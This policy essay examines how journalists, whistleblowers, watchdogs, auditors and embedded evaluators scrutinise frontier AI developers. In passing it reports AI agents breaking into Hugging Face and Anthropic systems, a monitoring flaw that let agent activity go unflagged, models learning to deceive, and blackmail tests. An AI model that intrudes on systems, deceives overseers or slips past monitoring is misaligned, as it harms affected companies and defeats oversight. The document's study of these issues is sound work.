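Amodei had some reason to complain. The Axios headline was about "surrendering human free will", while most of the evidence was about leaving particular decisions to AI. The article also mentioned that he wanted humans to stay in charge in many cases. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reported that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks included a statement in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in safety-critical cases.

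The story reported opinions and did not identify a hazard. Those opinions could still matter for safety if they influence how Anthropic trains its models, but the story did not show how many employees hold them or whether they have had that influence. The only clear result was a public statement of Amodei's position. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he added that it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

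### What does the press cover well?

The press is good at covering how AI companies behave, what their products do and who is leaving. These subjects are relatively easy to report because every departing employee at OpenAI received exit papers and anyone can test a chatbot.

Resignations also attract a lot of attention, whether or not they reveal anything new. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days. But Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that his worry was about the future. The warning may be right, but it did not give a regulator a specific fault to investigate.

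Reporters seldom learn what happens in training, internal safety tests or security. Few people understand a training run well enough to explain what went wrong, and a company could probably guess which of them had talked. The Financial Times' 2025 report that OpenAI had cut testing time was an exception. More often the public depends on the company to disclose problems, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it reported six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

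Coverage of security has improved since the Hugging Face attack, partly because outsiders can test some of that security themselves. Independent researchers told the New York Times that they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. None of the five stories explained how training had made a model dangerous.

### Why do insiders matter more at AI companies?

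A worried engineer at Diablo Canyon could talk to the NRC's resident inspectors, but American AI companies have no resident inspectors. Their employees can take concerns to a manager, to a government official who has probably never seen the company's systems, or to a reporter.

Insiders such as George Galatis at Millstone were important at nuclear plants too, but the NRC could check their complaints against plant records. A reporter who hears that an AI company ignores its monitoring alarms usually cannot examine the logs. This makes documents especially valuable, but copying them often gets insiders into legal trouble.

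AI employees may also have a lot of money at stake. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said this showed he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned a stake in his previous employer, OpenAI, which could in theory benefit from bad news about a rival. Someone who has spent five years at one company would usually have far more to lose by speaking out.

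### What protects insiders?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier AI developers from punishing some employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems and give whoever uses it monthly updates.

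SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments limited it to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. Those employees are protected only if they report a violation of SB 53 or a catastrophic danger, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

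Suppose a safety researcher had warned the attorney general that OpenAI's agents might break into another company. SB 53 would protect the researcher only if they had reasonable cause to think such a failure could lead to a catastrophe. This part of the law would not protect an engineer in another department who gave the same warning. Neither employee would be protected for going to a newspaper.

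European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and the European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if officials fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But it covers violations of the law, not every dangerous decision, and it probably does little for an engineer whose employer and workplace are in San Francisco.

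Several proposals in Congress would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues favour this standard because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. A similar amendment to the annual defence bill would also protect contractors.

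Company policies can protect employees who raise concerns more than the law does, but only if employees can rely on them. The "right to warn" letter asked developers to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raise safety concerns, to create anonymous channels, and to accept public disclosure when those channels failed. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found that only OpenAI, of seven developers, had published its full whistleblowing policy.

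That summer the AI Whistleblower Initiative, led by Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article on Congress, campaigned for the other developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. A published policy lets outsiders see who would investigate a complaint and lets employees study the rules without alerting anyone, but it doesn't show whether managers follow them. OpenAI had a published policy when it fired the three researchers, and nobody outside the company can say whether the policy worked.

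### Do news organizations have conflicts of interest?

All five news organizations that broke these stories have had financial or legal ties to AI developers.

| News organization | Story | Tie to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Vox | OpenAI's exit agreements | Its parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI a week after the second story |
| Reuters | Meta's chatbot rules | It has licensed news to Meta for its chatbot since 2024 |
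| The New York Times | Ignored warnings at OpenAI | It sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in 2023, and later licensed its work to Amazon |
| The Wall Street Journal | The fired researchers | Its parent company has a deal with OpenAI reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years |
| Axios | Views inside Anthropic | OpenAI agreed in 2025 to help pay for new local newsrooms |

These ties did not stop Reuters from embarrassing Meta or the Journal from reporting on OpenAI's firings. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many stories editors decided not to pursue.

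The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI creates the opposite risk, because the newspaper might benefit if the public thinks badly of the company. Its story about the warnings is easier to trust because it relied on emails, and OpenAI could challenge any misquotation. The Axios story deserves a little more caution because it relied partly on unnamed sources and quoted two OpenAI leaders criticizing views it attributed to people at Anthropic. There is no sign that OpenAI's money influenced the story, but those leaders work for a rival of Anthropic and had an obvious interest in the subject.

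### Are the companies' complaints about coverage fair?

Headlines are often worse than the articles, as with the blackmail tests of Claude Opus 4. In August 2026 Futurism published *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026), but the article's summary says only that Amodei was reportedly concerned that new hires did not share the company's mission.

Companies also have trouble answering anonymous claims. Anthropic cannot easily disprove a report that "some employees" hold a view, because in a large company some employees probably hold almost any view.

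But a company's denial can mislead too. Altman said he had not known about OpenAI's threat to former employees' equity, and readers had little way to judge this until Vox published papers he had signed.

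## Do civil-society watchdogs have the means to watch AI developers?

A few civil-society watchdogs have enough money and expertise to do serious work on AI developers, but neither gives them a right to see a company's records.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. They relied on public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies.

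| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Previous grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D | No |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | No |

The five companies that answered the survey received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the reviewers more to credit and was itself one of the indicators. Another indicator rewarded companies for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute had organized. A company could take safety seriously and still reject that proposal. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they probably did not change the ranking much.

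### What can a scorecard detect?

A scorecard built on public documents works well for finding missing policies, vague thresholds and abandoned promises. For example, the Future of Life Institute compared old and new frameworks and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

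It is much worse at detecting when a company does not follow its own policies. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

The attack on Hugging Face soon exposed this weakness. In the July scorecard, reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, praising its broad tests and its work with outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the results on July 7, nine days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The reviewers could not have known that OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests. They did sensibly advise the company to assess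 the risks of internal use before using models widely in-house, which was fairly close to the problem.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter method. It divided eight promises that companies had made to the White House into 30 yes-or-no questions, and gave each of 16 companies a point on a question only if the company's own publications showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13% and the average was 53%. Apple's score may partly reflect a late start, since it signed in July 2024, five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

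Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. As Wang and colleagues point out, a zero could mean that a company had weak security or kept its security private, and most of the promises did not require companies to publish anything.

The method also excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This was fair to the companies because each could control its own score, but it left out evidence such as William Saunders's testimony about weak security at OpenAI. OpenAI was not among the 11 companies that scored zero on this promise.

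### Trackers and complaints

Some groups track particular promises instead of grading whole companies. The Midas Project, a small American non-profit, monitored the safety frameworks that companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final version of its framework, which xAI published that August.

Trackers are easy to start but difficult to maintain. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, created two detailed ones, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. The Future of Life Institute still listed them as important related work in July 2026, but neither had changed since September 2025. A website that depends on one person may not last two years, but La Porte wanted watchers who could keep making demands for generations.

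Watchdogs can also complain to an official with legal power. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its safety framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The complaint made good use of a published promise, but only the state attorney general can sue under that part of the law.

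### Have companies changed because of watchdogs?

The clearest effect of the AI Safety Index is that companies answer its questions. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for the Future of Life Institute that five companies had joined its survey for the first time. The number was still five in July 2026, though xAI had stopped responding. The answers give the public new information, but filling in a survey does not make a model safer.

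The Future of Life Institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will create reputational pressure. There is little sign that the grades have changed how companies develop models. Four of the highest-ranked companies weakened their pledges to pause while the institute was grading them. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks, but they faced legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, which probably mattered more than the grades.

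Watchdogs had more influence over OpenAI's plan to become an ordinary for-profit company. Coalitions of charities and former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI said its non-profit parent would keep control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The attorneys general could have challenged the restructuring in court, which gave the groups more leverage than they get from publishing a bad grade. The decision concerned the company's governance, and its effect on safety is uncertain.

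### Expertise

AI companies can pay experts far more than a charity can. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 staff, and matching those awards for 35 people would cost about $52.5 million a year on top of salaries.

Companies also hire the people who watch them. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak of Britain's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tested models, led a well-known paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning. Both later joined OpenAI, which fired them in the dispute that followed METR's investigation. People who make this move can still use their understanding of outside evaluators to help them from inside the company, as Korbak did. But the outside group has to find a replacement, and its remaining staff may hesitate to offend a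 company they might later work for.

### The cost of an audit

Which shortages matter most depends on what an auditor wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing jobs. They varied each probe's size, its access to the model's internal workings, and the number of queries it could make to the model.

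When auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and a larger probe helped more than access to the model's internals. An auditor with little access could therefore partly compensate with more testing. Internal access was decisive when a developer might cheat by passing off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. For detecting lies by language models, access to the first internal layer was crucial, while more questions and larger probes helped modestly.

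This puts watchdogs that can only use public products at a disadvantage, because extra testing does the least to make up for limited access when the company is trying to deceive them. But the experiments give little indication of what a real audit would cost. In them, "compute" meant the size of the probe, which had at most 200,000 adjustable numbers and could be trained on a laptop. Anyone can download the four language models that were tested.

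Testing AI agents on long tasks costs more. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs for their 2025 *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or nearly $2 a run. Testing for common faults is affordable at that price. But if an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a tester would need about 30,000 runs, costing about $60,000, for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Testing four new models this way would cost about $240,000, and the tester would still have to recognize any dangerous runs.

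### Donors and ties to the industry

The Future of Life Institute has the money to be independent mainly because of one donor. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015, but the reviewers still gave a failing grade to xAI, the company Musk founded.

Many other AI safety groups depend on a few foundations, some of which have ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's largest funders. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and its former leader, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so Anthropic shareholders may eventually fund more watchdogs.

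Because of these ties, a group that praises Anthropic should disclose who pays for its work, and the few groups with unrelated donors are more valuable. The ties do not show that anyone has been lenient with the company.

METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. This is a reasonable compromise for a group that needs to run expensive models. But a company can withdraw credits much more easily than Alyeska can stop funding its citizens' council in Alaska.

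### Terms of service and safe harbour

A safety tester often has to do what a company's terms of service forbid, such as getting around a model's safeguards. The company could then close the tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. It also proposed that companies stop suspending these researchers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities or another independent body vet the researchers. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposals.

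Companies have adopted parts of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid people who found ways around certain safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with including catastrophic risks in its reward programme. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research, but each company decides whether to adopt it.

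A reward programme is narrower than the protection Longpre and colleagues wanted, because the company chooses which models and dangers to include and can restrict what testers publish. OpenAI's 2025 contest to bypass its protections against biological misuse was open only to selected applicants, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but harder to justify if it also prevents testers from saying that a safeguard failed.

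### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticized it, according to NBC News. The subpoenas were part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home during dinner. In it, OpenAI requested private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was supporting. Tyler Johnston, the head of the Midas Project, said OpenAI also wanted to know who funded his group and whom it had talked to about the restructuring.

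Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. The question was legitimate, because the public should know if a company's rival is secretly funding a watchdog. Both Encode and the Midas Project denied receiving money from Musk. OpenAI's request for messages about SB 53 is harder to defend, since the bill was not part of Musk's lawsuit. Even Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

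Calvin said Encode declined to hand over the documents and OpenAI did not pursue the matter. SB 53 became law that September, so the subpoenas did not silence the campaign, but they did burden small groups. Johnston said insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project, partly because of the subpoena.

The dispute also complicates the AI Safety Index, because Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, was one of the seven experts who graded companies for it in July 2026. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but OpenAI might reasonably object to a grade from someone whose organization it had subpoenaed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether Revanur graded OpenAI more harshly than the other reviewers did.

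### The dispute over Cathedral's test

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's standing invitation to outside researchers and had not arranged a private test with the company. The agents got in through business software from other suppliers and reached salary details and staff messages.

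Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the start-up had broken the programme's rules, failed to disclose all its activity and exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He thought the problems were real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His comments appear in a Chinese summary of the Post's article, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

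The test led Anthropic to close the access route. But Cathedral is a poor model for a civil-society watchdog. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies had hired it. It sells cybersecurity, so it benefits when a famous company looks vulnerable. It can also afford lawyers to argue about what a testing programme allows. A university researcher who received the same accusation from Anthropic might stop testing.

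### What the Union of Concerned Scientists had

The Union of Concerned Scientists could do useful work on nuclear safety with very few engineers. Robert Pollard joined it after resigning from the NRC in 1976, and David Lochbaum joined in 1996 after 17 years in the industry. Both already understood reactors, and the NRC's public files gave them plenty of material. Lochbaum used the agency's inspection reports to describe 14 near misses at American plants in a report on 2010.

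No one could write the same report about AI developers, because there is no public set of inspection reports and California's incident reports are confidential. Anyone trying would have to combine what companies disclosed, what reporters learned and what METR had permission to publish. The union also benefited because reactors changed slowly, so an engineer who learned one design could use that knowledge for decades. The union could even use the regulator's internal memos at the core-cooling hearings.

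### Expert watchdogs and cheap AI tools

A lack of expertise is less of an obstacle for the best-known AI watchdogs than for most neighbours of a nuclear plant. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, who helped grade companies for the AI Safety Index, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a nuclear campaign group, had no comparable experts among its founders. But these AI watchdogs are few, and the companies keep hiring from them.

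AI tools also make document review much cheaper. Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for evidence on each of their 480 combinations of company and question, then checked the results themselves. At 500 words a page, the 600,000 pages that the Boeing committee received would come to about 400 million tokens. Processing them with a model that costs $3 per million tokens would cost $1,200. A small charity could afford to start such a review, though people would still have to check the important findings.

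Testing is getting easier to automate too. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how models behave as agents. It found large differences in safety, with downloadable models doing worst. Because the tracker tests behaviour, it can show when a model behaves less safely than its system card describes, which a scorecard based on documents cannot do.

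But cheaper tools help most with material that watchdogs already have. A charity with $1,200 still cannot make an AI company hand over 600,000 pages. It may also have to use a model made by one of the companies it is investigating, and that company sets the price and the rules for using it.

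## What would give AI developers stronger outside watchers?

Stronger outside watching requires that people who work for neither the company nor the government be able to examine AI developers and act on what they find. Most current proposals would have more people examine developers, and auditors and assessors inside the companies could show the public much more. But most would give the public little new power to act on the findings, and few would let anyone outside demand an answer or take a developer to court.

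### Frontier AI auditing

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because it may be using a riskier model internally than the one it offers the public. Auditors would study its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Computing power the company could not account for might point to an undisclosed training run.

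The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and some internal documents | Undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
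| 3 | Several years | All models and training data, and any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for every frontier developer and Level 2 soon for the leading ones, but do not think Levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. Level 2 would be much better than Level 1 because auditors would rerun some of the company's tests and check whether it had followed its own release procedure. However, auditors at both levels assume that the company is not actively lying.

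Brundage and colleagues propose fairly strict rules on independence. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting work. Payment could not depend on the audit's result, and an audit firm could not rely heavily on one client. Other industries often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as too much to come from one client. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least ten clients to keep each one to 10%, and there may not be that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They also want alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, and an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one Congress created for financial auditing after the Enron scandal.

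The public would see much less than the auditor. The company's board, its senior executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the auditor would confirm was fair. The summary would be more reliable than a system card, and customers or insurers could use it to put pressure on the company. But a campaign group that disagreed with the conclusions would have little evidence to challenge them.

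### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the September 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, recommends starting with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents can access, and whether its models have dangerous goals.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows why working inside a company helps outside reviewers find flaws. Its researcher found that changing a single setting could make Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, which the monitoring system would then probably miss. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing how Anthropic's systems worked.

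Charnock and colleagues describe four options for what to publish about an assessment: nothing, a statement that it happened, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the limits of the work and any advice the company has not followed. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because it disliked them. The evaluators would disclose whether a removal affected their conclusions, and the company would then publish its own plan for responding.

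Evaluators would have no power to halt anything, but they would take serious concerns to a senior employee and then to the board or a similar body. As the practice matured, they would take unresolved dangers to the government.

The paper also mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. These might persuade more companies to take part, but they could mislead readers. Suppose ten companies agree to assessments, three get bad results, and those three withdraw. The public would see seven good reports and might conclude that the whole industry was safe. METR allowed companies to withdraw without public notice from its first report on several developers. A better clause would let a company leave but require the evaluator to announce the withdrawal.

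### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that evaluators at Anthropic could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

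A separate source told Reuters that the information the companies consider valuable is often what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method might explain both why a model is so capable and why it has learned to deceive. A general promise of editorial independence doesn't resolve that conflict, so the exact terms matter.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations.

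| Assessment | What the company can remove | What the assessor can disclose about removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Whether METR thinks they were justified |
| METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether METR's findings depended on it |
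| Apollo at OpenAI, terms announced in November | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because it is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can remove under broad terms. It states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it implies.

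Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it also gives the company some control over which of its employees' warnings become public. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. The assessment by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, looks more like consulting than auditing because Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but Brundage and colleagues would keep such work separate from audits.

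### What is promised and what is required?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they accepted in December. By December 31, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

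The accord is voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish its audit, invite public comment or protect whistleblowers. A company could meet the December deadline by giving an auditor a very narrow task. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai's firm could profit from stricter rules, but it is a good question.

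Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that each developer "annually retain a third party" to check its compliance with the section on safety frameworks. A developer can't skip the audit when it has something to hide, which is a clear advantage over the accord. But the developer hires the auditor, and a developer that promises little in its framework could pass easily.

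Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication Transformer. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
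- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These bills would mainly strengthen the government. Outsiders might benefit indirectly, by commenting on the new regulator's draft rules. But agencies usually do not have to invite comments on a decision about a single company's product, so a public hearing on a model would need its own provision in the law.

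The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would help some outsiders scrutinize AI developers. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the company would have a stronger basis for suing and could use the lawsuit to demand internal records. But only someone a model had already harmed could do this, so the rule would not help a researcher who thought a developer's monitoring was inadequate and wanted to investigate before an accident.

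### A hearing, a public docket and guaranteed money

Outside watchers of nuclear power and the Alaskan oil industry have each lacked some of what they needed. Nuclear intervenors could join a hearing and use a public docket, the file of documents in a case, but Congress has barred the NRC from paying their expenses since the early 1980s. Alaska's citizens' council has secure funding and some access, but it has no hearing to join and almost no right to sue. A good system for AI would give outside watchers hearings and a public docket as well as secure funding and access.

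Living near a reactor usually gives someone standing to intervene in regulatory proceedings about it, but proximity can't serve as the test for an AI model. A regulator could instead admit groups with relevant expertise, or organizations that the model had harmed. It could even admit groups without the concrete injury needed to sue in federal court, though they might then be unable to appeal if they lost.

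Inviting written comments would be easier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Microsoft opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment in September 2026. This was a useful step, but Microsoft can ignore the comments. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

A public docket could contain each developer's safety framework, audit reports with any removals marked, incident reports, and the company's replies to recommendations. Outsiders also cannot easily criticize a test if they don't know what it measures, but the federal government has been becoming less open about its own testing. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish its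 framework for reviewing AI models, which large companies had seen. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later refused to give key documents on its testing framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them.

A levy could fund citizen experts. If each of the accord's six signatories paid $2 million a year, it would raise $12 million, nearly three times what Alaska's council receives from Alyeska. An independent board would need to award the money so that companies could not choose their critics. California already makes utilities pay groups that contribute substantially to the state utility regulator's decisions. This rewards useful work, but the payment comes afterwards, so small groups need other money until then.

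The federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites offers communities grants, initially up to $50,000, to hire technical advisers. A grant of that size could pay an expert to read and question an audit of an AI developer, though it would not pay for even a Level 1 audit.

A limited right to sue would be the most direct way to give outsiders power. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, citizens can generally sue a polluter for breaking the law after giving 60 days' notice. A similar rule for AI could start with duties a court can easily check, such as hiring an auditor or publishing a report on time. This right would be much narrower than Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism.

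### Objections

Security is a serious objection to a public docket. But the NRC has long handled sensitive information in contested cases by letting approved participants read it under a protective order, and AI cases could work the same way. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who use company computers in a company office can pose less security risk than those who connect over the internet.

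Delay is a stronger objection to hearings on individual models than to comments on a general testing standard or lawsuits over a missing report, which need not delay a release. The objection is particularly strong when an update would fix a dangerous fault, but a regulator could reduce this problem by allowing urgent repairs and reviewing them afterwards.

Auditors may also become too close to the companies that choose them, and the small number of qualified evaluators makes this worse. Government evaluators are vulnerable to political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could face similar pressure. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026)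 notes that critics have attacked some non-profit evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

No single group of evaluators will satisfy everyone, so it would be sensible to have several and let outsiders compare their work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing auditors have diverse funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, with several governments helping to choose the board. This would make the body harder to capture, though it would probably take years to arrange.

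Finally, if outside groups had a right to sue or intervene, rivals could use it to slow a competitor or obtain its documents. OpenAI's suspicion that Elon Musk was funding its critics shows how quickly companies can suspect a rival's involvement, even without proof. The law could exclude competitors, make groups disclose their funders, and send any penalties to the government. These rules wouldn't stop a rival from secretly helping a sincere group, but a judge could still dismiss a weak case early, and a strong case is worth hearing even if a rival benefits.

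### Which proposals suit frequent releases?

Separate audits of every model would be affordable for the largest developers but hard to staff. A company that released a model every two weeks would need 26 audits a year, which would cost about $8 million to $16 million at Level 1. Three-week audits would overlap and require two teams, while three-month audits would require six or seven teams at once. The approval required by the MONITOR Act could also cause a backlog unless the regulator approved similar models in groups.

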